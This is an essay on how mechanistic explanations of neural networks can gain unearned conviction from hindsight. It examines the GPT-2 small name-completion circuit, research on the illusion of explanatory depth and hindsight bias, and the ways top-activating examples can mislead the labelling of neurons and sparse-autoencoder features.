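# Hindsight plausibility in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

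## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it can mislead

A mechanistic explanation describes a neural network's behavior by naming internal parts, what each part computes, and how the parts combine. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability write these explanations because nobody designs the inside of a modern network. Developers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and the resulting mechanism comes without documentation.

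*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organization produces some phenomenon. On this view, the researcher has to show that a part of the network helps cause the behavior, not just that its activity rises and falls with the behavior. An explanation can be detailed and persuasive even when this causal claim is false.

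### Name completion in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a text, it computes a score for every possible next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The researchers generated 100,000 sentences of this type from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

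The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds something to every list. The numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input are its activations. Within a layer, MLPs process each position in the text separately. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 144, move information from some positions to others. At each position, a head divides a fixed amount of weight, called attention, among that position and the earlier ones. It reads from each in proportion to its weight, transforms what it read, and adds the result to the list at the current position. To describe a head, a researcher has to find out where its attention goes and what it adds. After the last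 layer, the model uses the list at the final position (here the word "to") to score possible next tokens.

Wang and colleagues measured the behavior by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This averaged 3.56, although the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Because the measure compares only the two names, the explanation covers why the model prefers one to the other, but not why it expects a name there at all.

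A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behavior. Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, with a three-step explanation of how it works.

1. **Find the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads put their attention on the first "John" and write its position into the list. Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, deliver much the same signal by a longer route.
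2. **Suppress it.** At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pick up that signal from the second "John" and pass it on to the last group of heads, where it lowers the attention on "John".
3. **Copy the other.** The name mover heads, also at "to", now have most of their attention on "Mary", and they copy that name to the output.

It is more or less the procedure a person would write down if asked to program the task.

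### The order in which the story came together

The researchers started from a behavior they had already seen, which they chose partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". So before tracing anything inside the network, they knew the output and one sensible way of producing it.

They then examined the model's internals, working backward from the output. For each head in turn, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence that has three unrelated names, and recorded how the logit difference changed. This is a targeted form of activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. They did not know the result at this step, and all 144 heads might have mattered a little. Instead, a handful in the late layers mattered a lot. Replacing any of three heads sharply lowered the logit difference, and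 replacing either of two others raised it.

Wang and colleagues next found that the three helpful heads had, on average, 0.59 of their attention on the right name. They inferred that these heads find the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and called them name mover heads. By then they already knew that the answer was "Mary", that the heads attended to "Mary", and that the heads pushed the output toward "Mary". These were nearly all the facts the label had to explain, so a label that connected them was almost certain to fit.

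The researchers ran two checks after labeling the heads "name movers". In the first, they compared how much attention a head put on a name with how strongly it pushed the output toward that name, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This mostly restates the pattern as a number. The second check was more demanding, because the label could easily have failed it. They took the activations for a name from early in the network, passed them through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and looked for the name among the top five output tokens. It appeared there more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

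Other labels in the same diagram have less evidence behind them, though the diagram does not show this. The duplicate token heads are named for attending from the second "John" to the first. On strings of random tokens, the same two heads also attend strongly to earlier copies of the current token, and a patching experiment on these heads and the induction heads together supported the idea that they carry the position of the first "John". But Wang and colleagues write that they lacked time to examine the duplicate token heads' weights to see whether the heads really detect repeats and copy positions. Researchers had previously described induction heads as helping to continue a repeated sequence. In this circuit their output instead serves as a pointer to a position, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how.

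Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing the heads' activations with uninformative average values. If these heads do the copying, the behavior should collapse, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as "backup name mover heads". Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and one favors "John". Wang and colleagues write in the main text that the eighth seems to copy the second "John", but in an appendix that it writes negatively.

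Wang and colleagues suggest that the takeover happens because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, so the model may have learned to work around missing pieces. They also suggest that the two heads that push against the right answer (the "negative name movers") serve to hedge the model's predictions and protect it from very confident mistakes. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the findings, and no experiment in the paper gives evidence for or against either. The paper fairly presents the first as a hypothesis and the second as speculation, but people tend to drop such qualifications when they retell guesses like these.

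The three-step explanation also leaves out much of the network. It includes no role for the MLPs, but GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty, because an analysis may find a real causal pathway without showing whether that pathway is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behavior.

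Wang and colleagues were open about the order of events, so none of this involved misreporting. Statisticians call the dishonest version "hypothesizing after results are known". *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) gives the classic case, in which a researcher fits a theory to an exploratory finding and then reports it as though the theory had come first. But even when an analyst is honest about choosing a label to fit known results, the fit is not evidence for the label. *Reproducibility* (2025) points out that AI venues do not require researchers to register their predictions in advance, so readers of other papers often cannot tell whether the explanation or the results came first.

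### Plausibility, faithfulness and hindsight

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the network computes. Researchers had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

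Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary program that highlights the words its answer supposedly depended on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right, but random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People will make better decisions with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers. Yet every highlight is false by design, so an explanation can be useful and popular with its users without being faithful. They conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Under this rule, the resemblance between the three steps in name completion and what a person would do is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

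Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and researchers measure it indirectly. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn" and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers use various proxies with different underlying assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. But an explanation can get every output right by steps the network never takes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call Wang and colleagues' criterion behavioral faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory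 faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer.

Hindsight plausibility is plausibility that comes from fitting an explanation to results already seen, rather than from a test the explanation could have failed. The phrase is not standard. Researchers mostly write about plausible but unfaithful explanations, "interpretability illusions" (convincing interpretations that later turn out to be false), or "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) raises the corresponding worry about "human-imposed narratives". These terms all describe wrong explanations, but a true explanation can also have hindsight plausibility, because the phrase describes where the conviction came from. When Wang and colleagues first proposed the name mover label, it had little support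 beyond hindsight plausibility, and the copying test then gave it better support.

The two negative heads show how easily the naming step can accommodate unexpected findings. They share the name movers' attention pattern but push the output away from the names they read. An explanation based on heads that deliver the right answer gave no reason to expect this, yet the analysts could put the heads in a class of their own. The class is real enough (the copying test with its sign reversed gave 98%). Still, it is hard to think of a pattern that the analysts would have left unnamed at that step.

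In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues criticize their own field on this point. They divide the work into three stages: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. The second stage produces hypotheses, and they say faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones. Treating such hypotheses as conclusions, they write, has "regrettably been commonplace". One reason they give is that validation takes a lot of time and mental labor, which is consistent with the checks missing from the name-completion study. Arthur Conmy worked on both that study and the review.

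### What an explanation has to risk

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation has to meet four requirements before it counts as a valid mechanistic explanation.

- **Model-level.** It concerns the network itself. Software around the network, such as the procedure that picks a word from the scores, is a separate subject.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network. Their everyday counterexample is a pen that falls off a desk because "the aether" pushed a bottle into it: the account has causes and effects in order, but there is no aether.
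- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things and skips the steps. A correlation does not qualify either, and neither does a purpose, as in "the heart exists to pump blood".
- **Falsifiable.** It yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

The three-step story at least tries to meet all four requirements. The remark about hedging does not, since it gives the negative heads a purpose but no causal history. However, a false explanation can still meet the requirements, because they only determine what sort of claim it makes. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation has to be falsifiable before anyone can rely on it to debug a model. In their view, a falsifiable claim about a network's internals needs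 a stable part to refer to, interventions with predictable effects, and a clear criterion of failure, and many current interpretations don't meet these conditions.

Whether an explanation convinces people, whether it fits the data in hand, and whether it survives tests it could have failed are three separate questions. The first is about plausibility, and people's reactions answer it. The other two correspond to accuracy and fruitfulness, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines using ideas from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. The accuracy of an explanation $E$ is $P(x_T \mid E)$, the probability it gives to the observations $x_T$ that the researchers fitted it to. Its fruitfulness is $P(x_I \mid E)$, the probability it gives to observations $x_I$ that they did not have at the time. With hindsight, an analyst can keep adjusting $E$ until its accuracy is as high as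 they like, but they cannot raise its fruitfulness this way.

Wang and colleagues ran one test of the third kind. If the circuit works by suppressing repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model prefer the wrong name more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two names and the part in which John gives something away. As predicted, the model preferred the wrong name more often, 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra "John" in the same place as a control, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not cause the increase.

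It held only in part, however. Taken literally, the three steps leave no name to output when both names are repeated, but the model was right about three times in four. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the analysis had not covered. Any explanation in which repetition counts against a name predicts the same errors, whichever heads it attributes the effect to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

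## Hindsight bias and the illusion of explanatory depth

Someone who reads the three steps for name completion will probably feel that they know how GPT-2 small picks "Mary". Psychologists have tested how far people can trust such a feeling, mostly by asking them about household devices. They have also tested whether people who know an outcome can still judge how likely it was beforehand. Anyone who labels the parts of a neural network after seeing the results faces both problems.

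Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. On this view, understanding is an ability that people show by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or answering questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The sense of understanding is a feeling that often accompanies this ability. It helps people judge when they know enough to stop looking, which is useful because complete knowledge of almost anything would take far too long to acquire. But the feeling can come too early. When a label for an attention head feels right, a researcher feels less need to run the tedious check that might show it to be wrong.

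### Rozenblit and Keil's experiments

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) tested people's estimates of their own knowledge in twelve studies. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the basic procedure. Participants first learned a 7-point rating scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as can openers and zippers. For four of the items, they wrote an explanation whose steps had to form a causal chain. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and finally read an expert's explanation.

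Participants also repeatedly re-rated how much they had known at the start. According to Ylikoski, these ratings dropped strongly each time, across several studies, and participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop after participants read the expert's text is the most interesting, because people who have just read a correct explanation could easily persuade themselves that they knew it all along.

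People overestimated their knowledge far less when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (the plots of films). General overconfidence would have raised all of these ratings, so it can't be the whole explanation. Mechanistic explanations of networks describe parts and what they cause, which is the kind of knowledge people misjudged most.

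Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes of the illusion, one of which is that people confuse what they remember with what they could work out by looking. Someone holding a can opener can see how the wheel and the blade meet, and this feels like something they already knew. The illusion was most robust for things with visible mechanisms. A researcher looking at a plot of attention weights may similarly mistake what they can work out from the plot for something they already knew.

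Another cause is lack of practice. People rarely explain how a zipper works, so they have few past failures to learn from. They also have trouble testing themselves because such an explanation has no clear end point. A person either knows the capital of Peru or doesn't, but an explanation of a zipper could stop at the slider, the shape of the teeth, or the properties of the metal.

The remaining cause is a confusion between levels of a system, which Chromik, Eiband and colleagues call label/mechanism confusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). This confusion needs a longer discussion because mechanistic explanations of networks consist largely of labels.

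### Knowing what a part is called

Ylikoski illustrates the confusion with a car. A person explains that the brakes stop the car, and perhaps that the brakes have lines and pads. Each of those parts has its own mechanism, made up of further parts. The person feels a rush of insight on seeing what the brakes do, and wrongly assumes that they also understand the levels below. Chromik and colleagues similarly describe people who can name and describe the top-level parts and often assume that they understand the whole system.

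The same thing can happen with "duplicate token head". Wang and colleagues left open the question at the next level down, which is how the head's weights detect a repeat. A reader who has learned the name can still retell all three steps fluently, and the retelling will not reveal the gap. Ylikoski's criterion would reveal it. Someone who knew how the head detects repeats could say what it would do if the second "John" were in capitals or came three hundred words after the first, but a reader who knows only the name would have to guess.

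Names of car parts are also safer than names of attention heads in that engineers designed the brake pad to do what its name suggests. A head's name is only an analyst's hypothesis about what the head does, but it no longer looks like a hypothesis once other people use it as an ordinary noun.

Labels also make circular explanations easy to miss. "The head copies the name because it is a name mover" sounds like an explanation, but the second half only repeats the first. Ylikoski lists circular reasoning among the likely sources of illusory understanding in science, because theoretical terms are often hard to define and people have trouble spotting circularity outside formal logic. Rewriting an explanation as an explicit argument can help, although Ylikoski concedes that it does little against filler terms, which stand in for a mechanism nobody has described. Wang and colleagues' copying test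 was useful because it examined what the head's weights do with a name instead of relying on the label.

Knowing where something happens can also mislead people into thinking they understand how it happens. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, give the example of people who believe they understand how memories form because they understand the anatomy of the hippocampus, a brain region needed to form them. Activation patching provides this kind of knowledge. It can show that three late attention heads matter a great deal for name completion without showing what they do.

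Psychologists have also asked whether technical detail makes a bad explanation more satisfying. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that mostly restated the finding. Some of the explanations included an irrelevant remark about the brain. The remark made the bad explanations more satisfying to lay people and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) later found that a plain mention of the brain increased satisfaction about as much as neuroscience jargon did. However, Wilson and colleagues (2025) reported a failed replication, so this research only weakly supports the idea that technical terms make an explanation of a network persuasive.

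### What the drop in ratings measures

In three experiments, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for instance, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual account of Rozenblit and Keil's result is that people notice the gaps in their knowledge when they try to write an explanation. That account does not predict the lower ratings for unrelated things, because writing about zippers does not reveal gaps in a person's knowledge of snow.

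Perhaps failing at one explanation makes people doubt their knowledge in general. Or perhaps they misunderstood the rating question at first, and realized how much understanding it referred to only when they had to write an explanation. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) considers an account of the second kind, as does *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, which gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Participants who rate their understanding of a can opener may likewise be answering the easier question of whether they could use one.

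If some people gave high first ratings because they knew what something was for, rather than how it worked, the illusion is smaller than the drop in ratings suggests. Such ratings can still mislead. People who say they understand how an attention head works may likewise mean only that they know what it is for, and the listener may take them to mean more.

Meyers and colleagues' result also limits what researchers can learn from their own loss of confidence. If writing up a circuit makes them less sure of it, this could be because one step is weak, or because writing explanations makes people less sure of everything. They can't tell from the loss of confidence which step to check.

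### Knowing how an experiment came out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four ways it could have ended. He told some of them that one ending had occurred, but he gave each group a different ending, so most of them were told something false. People assigned a higher probability to an ending when they had been told it occurred. In another experiment, they did so even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending.

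The supposed ending also changed which facts in the description people thought were relevant. This effect is the closest match to what happens in interpretability, where an analyst has thousands of measurements of a network and knowing the output can affect which of them look important.

 

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) applied the same idea to scientific experiments. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo et al., 2023), all participants read how an experiment was set up. Some also read its result, while others considered that result only as a possibility. Those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely that repeating the experiment would produce the same result. Asking people to explain how the opposite result could have come about reduced the bias but did not remove it.

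The judgment about repeating the experiment is the more worrying one for circuit research. An analyst who finds the same few heads at work in 15 sentence templates must judge how likely those heads are to do the same in other cases. If knowing the result inflates that estimate, the analyst will test too few of those cases.

Attempts to replicate these studies have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts at Fischhoff's study. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated it with 890 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.60, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations between the groups. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to replicate it in studies that also looked at symptoms of depression. For Slovic and Fischhoff's study, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists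 one attempt, also by Chen and colleagues, which succeeded with 608 participants and d = 0.40. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that the average person who knows the result would rate it higher than about 66% of those who don't. The bias is probably real, but these results don't support treating it as large or universal.

Munnich and colleagues mostly did not find the hindsight bias they expected. They gave 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students short descriptions of four published studies on questions such as whether early television exposure delays language. One group explained why a given result might occur without knowing the actual results. Another group learned the result and explained it. A third received both the result and a ready-made explanation. Everyone then explained how a different result could have occurred, and rated how surprising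 the actual result was and how likely it was to replicate.

Among the online workers, those who did not know the results were the most surprised on all four topics, but the difference between groups was statistically significant for only one topic. Among the students, those with ready-made explanations were slightly more surprised than those who knew nothing, the reverse of the prediction. Knowing the result had a significant effect on expected replication in only one of the eight comparisons.

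Munnich and colleagues speculate that explaining a different result immediately beforehand may have removed the bias. That would be useful, because the exercise takes little effort. But Slovic and Fischhoff had used a similar exercise and still found some bias. Munnich and colleagues' first group had also explained the actual result before rating it, which may have made that result seem more likely to them too and narrowed the gap between the groups. Because every group did the exercise, the experiment cannot show whether it removed the bias.

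Explaining a result may have an effect beyond that of knowing it. Munnich and colleagues review several examples. Anderson and colleagues (1980) had people explain data showing that risk-taking makes firefighters better, or worse, at their job. People still believed the conclusion they had explained after learning that the data were fake. Wong (1995) gave participants either the real outcomes of studies on teaching or the opposite ones, and found that adding an explanation made the outcomes seem more obvious. An analyst who writes a paragraph on why a head attends to "Mary" may therefore become more confident without collecting new evidence.

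Thinking of alternatives can also backfire. Sanna and colleagues (2002) asked people for reasons why the war between the British and the Gurkhas might have ended differently. People asked for two reasons found a different ending more likely, but people asked for ten found it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that it was implausible. For someone explaining a circuit, one or two serious rival explanations may do more good than a long list. Writing down a prediction before the experiment avoids the problem, because there is no result yet to bias it.

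### People reading explanations of an AI model

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who read explanations of an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, and it used seven facts about the borrower.

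The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used program that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The average risk was 32%, and for one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The website colored each fact red or blue according to whether it raised or lowered the risk. These explanations show how much each input contributed but not how the trees produced the prediction, so they are not mechanistic. They also tend to hide interactions, where the effect of one fact depends on another.

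Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves. Both groups rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages, but only the online group did so before seeing any explanations.

| Average rating after... | With a moderator (40) | Online alone (107) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
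| writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings. But when participants predicted the model's outputs in eight questions, the moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, about one more than the 1.86 expected from random guessing. They had learned something, because their wrong answers were somewhat closer to the truth than guesses would have been.

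Both groups became significantly less confident after seeing their test scores, but not after merely taking the test. The online group's rating fell below the one it had given before seeing any explanations. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group. Chromik and colleagues think the reason is effort, since the moderated participants spent about 11 minutes writing and the online ones about 7. That is plausible, but the moderated group also had somebody watching and came from a university mailing list, and either difference could matter. Explaining something to oneself seems a less dependable check than finding out whether one's predictions were right.

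Everyone who took the study's prediction test had already seen the explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations helped. A rating of 4 meant only that a participant thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs. Someone could be right about that and still fail to predict a borrower's risk to within 20 percentage points.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their remarks show how the false confidence arose. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of other inputs, then came across a borrower who didn't fit. Some remembered simple rules, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk," and missed that another input, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some assumed that increasing an input would always move the risk in the same direction. When it didn't, they called the model illogical instead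 of questioning their assumption.

### Whether researchers share these biases

Researchers who spend months on a circuit know far more than lay people who spend ten minutes with a loan model, and they write explanations for a living, so lack of practice is less of a problem. They can also intervene on a network as often as they like. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers and the logit difference barely fell, they got the kind of correction that Chromik and colleagues' participants got from their test scores.

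Expertise does not seem to remove the illusion, however. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that psychologists have found it in experts as well as novices. There is also some evidence from people who work with AI. Chromik and colleagues report that the data scientists and machine learning engineers observed by Kaur and colleagues (2020) took interpretability tools' visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. This is the nearest evidence to the case of circuit researchers, but it concerns people who read a tool's output. Someone who builds an explanation from their own experiments may be more careful with it, or more attached to it.

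Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the illusion and in some ways have a harder task than Rozenblit and Keil's participants. Those participants could compare their answers with an expert's, but nobody has the correct explanation of GPT-2 small for researchers to compare theirs with. Scientists also depend on colleagues whose work they cannot fully assess, and they cannot judge from their own sense of understanding whether those colleagues understand. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but give no guidance on presenting explanations, which are often stated vaguely in the discussion section.

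Ylikoski also suggests that scientists may mistake their understanding of a tool for an understanding of the thing they use it to study. They can often study that thing only through difficult mathematics or models, and learning to use these is a real achievement. The suggestion fits interpretability particularly well. A researcher who has mastered activation patching and the algebra of attention heads understands those methods, but may not understand how the network completes a name.

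Ylikoski presents all this as testable hypotheses and says that there was little empirical research on them. Keil moved toward a similar view in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), which describes lay people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps and notes recent views that scientists "may not be so different". Shiffrin and colleagues go further, claiming that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do. They support this with arguments and historical cases but do not measure how common this overestimation is.

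In one of their cases, someone in the 1690s asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer and then explained in words why it was right. His explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. Because he already had the correct result when he explained it, the original problem could not reveal the mistake.

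Shiffrin and colleagues conclude that models which predict well can strengthen the illusion, because people mistake accurate prediction for an understanding of causes. They link this partly to trust in people who use such models successfully, a concern Messeri and Crockett have raised about AI in science. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) is more hopeful and recommends using formal models to expose illusions. The two positions are compatible if what matters is which predictions a model gets right. Newton's explanation, for example, fitted the problem he had solved, and only a changed problem would have revealed its flaw.

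None of these studies measured either bias in people who analyze circuits. It is reasonable to suspect from the evidence that these people have the same biases, but not to estimate how strong the biases are. A study could test this with a few changes to Chromik and colleagues' procedure. Circuit researchers could read about a published circuit, rate how well they understand it, predict what several new ablations would do, and rate their understanding again after seeing the results.

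## How the choice of examples and labels shapes the explanation

Before researchers can explain how the parts of a network combine, they have to name the parts. To name a neuron, which is a single number among a network's activations, they usually run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort the inputs by how active the neuron was, and look at the top 10 or 20. Then they work out what these have in common and name the neuron after it.

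Researchers also use the inputs that activate a feature most to interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes this as the existing approach for vision models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, interpreted each feature from the 50 image patches that activated it most, then ran its ablation experiments on the same patches. If a "landing gear" feature also responded weakly to many other things, neither step would reveal it.

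Here is a made-up example. A neuron is active on 5,000 passages in a collection of texts, and the top 20 are all football scores, such as "won 3–1". The obvious label is "football scores". But suppose the full set looks like this:

| Activation | Passages | Football scores among them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 to 8 | 900 | 180 |
| below 5 | 4,000 | 120 |
| all | 5,000 | 400 |

The label fits all of the top 20 passages but only 8% of the passages on which the neuron is active. The others contain page ranges, vote counts and dates like "1914–18". "Two numbers joined by a dash" would be a much better label, but the top 20 give no reason to prefer it to the narrower one.

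The 8% is the label's recall, the share of active inputs that it covers. Its precision is the share of football scores on which the neuron is active, which would be 80% if the collection had 500 football scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why a label needs both, using an imaginary neuron that responds only to pictures of pets. The label "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision.

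### One neuron on four datasets

A label can also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues searched four text collections for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Neuron 221 seemed to have three different meanings, depending on the collection. Someone who used only one collection would have found a clear label and no sign of the other meanings.

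Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (mixtures of neurons with randomly chosen weights), and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning should have one.

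Given the 14% figure, the annotators were probably seeing mostly real similarities. But a random direction looked as meaningful as a neuron, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations and the narrowness of the datasets. BERT represents a text as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where nearby points tend to represent texts with similar meanings. The sentences that activate a neuron most are the points farthest along one direction. Whatever the direction, these points often lie close together, so the sentences share a topic. But each dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, so a different dataset has a different cluster at the far end. Annotators also sometimes find patterns in unrelated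 sentences, which adds a little to the effect.

### Labels that hold only for strong activations

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoder features would have simpler meanings than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, found that features were more specific than neurons on average, but became less specific as their activation weakened.

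In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model label more than 500 features, using either the top-activating examples or examples from across the activation range. Labels based on top examples were concise and better at ruling out texts on which the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the texts on which it was weakly active. Labels based on the whole range missed fewer of those texts, but some were too broad to be informative. Anyone who tested the labels only on top examples would not have noticed the difference.

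Weak activations often mean something, so a label can't safely ignore them as noise. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this with odd-one-out questions. Each question showed five short texts, four that activated a feature to a similar degree and one that did not activate it. The researchers acted as the judges and found the odd one out 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75% even for weak activations. Each weak activation has less effect on the network than a strong one, but there can be far more of them, as in the football example.

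A feature can also stay inactive on texts that fit its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activated a feature, without any label, and asked for similar ones. They then checked whether the feature was active on the new texts. Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard interpretability measure, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

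Most features did well, and the failures were not simply due to bad texts. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four fifths of the features they sampled, mostly because these were active too rarely or stopped responding when their examples were shortened. They note that this may favor simpler features.

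Even the random choice of examples can change which features score best. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored feature labels in two language models by four methods, most of which test how well a label predicts when the feature is active. They then repeated the process with a new random draw of examples from the same collection. By three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

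Van der Ben and colleagues also found that scores for individual features changed when they switched text collections. Some features may be specific to one type of text, but the scores were unstable even between two collections of general web text. Paulo and colleagues had found that the choice of dataset made little difference, which is compatible with this result because the average scores in van der Ben and colleagues' study were fairly stable too. However, a researcher studying one particular feature can't rely on the average.

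### What training history can add

Even a label that matches a neuron's activations perfectly does not show that the network uses the neuron for anything. Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, argues that researchers who look only at the finished network are prone to just-so stories. Saphra compares these to the long-held European belief that a bird was honored to host a cuckoo's egg. The belief fitted what people saw, but Darwin's work on how such behavior evolves made it easier to see that the bird was being tricked. Patterns inside a network may be leftovers from earlier in training, like the human tailbone, or side effects that never had a function.

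*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra coauthored, describes a case of this kind. Some neurons are active for only one of the classes a network has to recognize, such as dogs. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand networks until Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that they damage performance. Ranadive and colleagues (2023) then explained them as a remnant of early training. A label like "dog neuron" could accurately describe when such a neuron is active but still mislead people into thinking that it helps the network recognize dogs.

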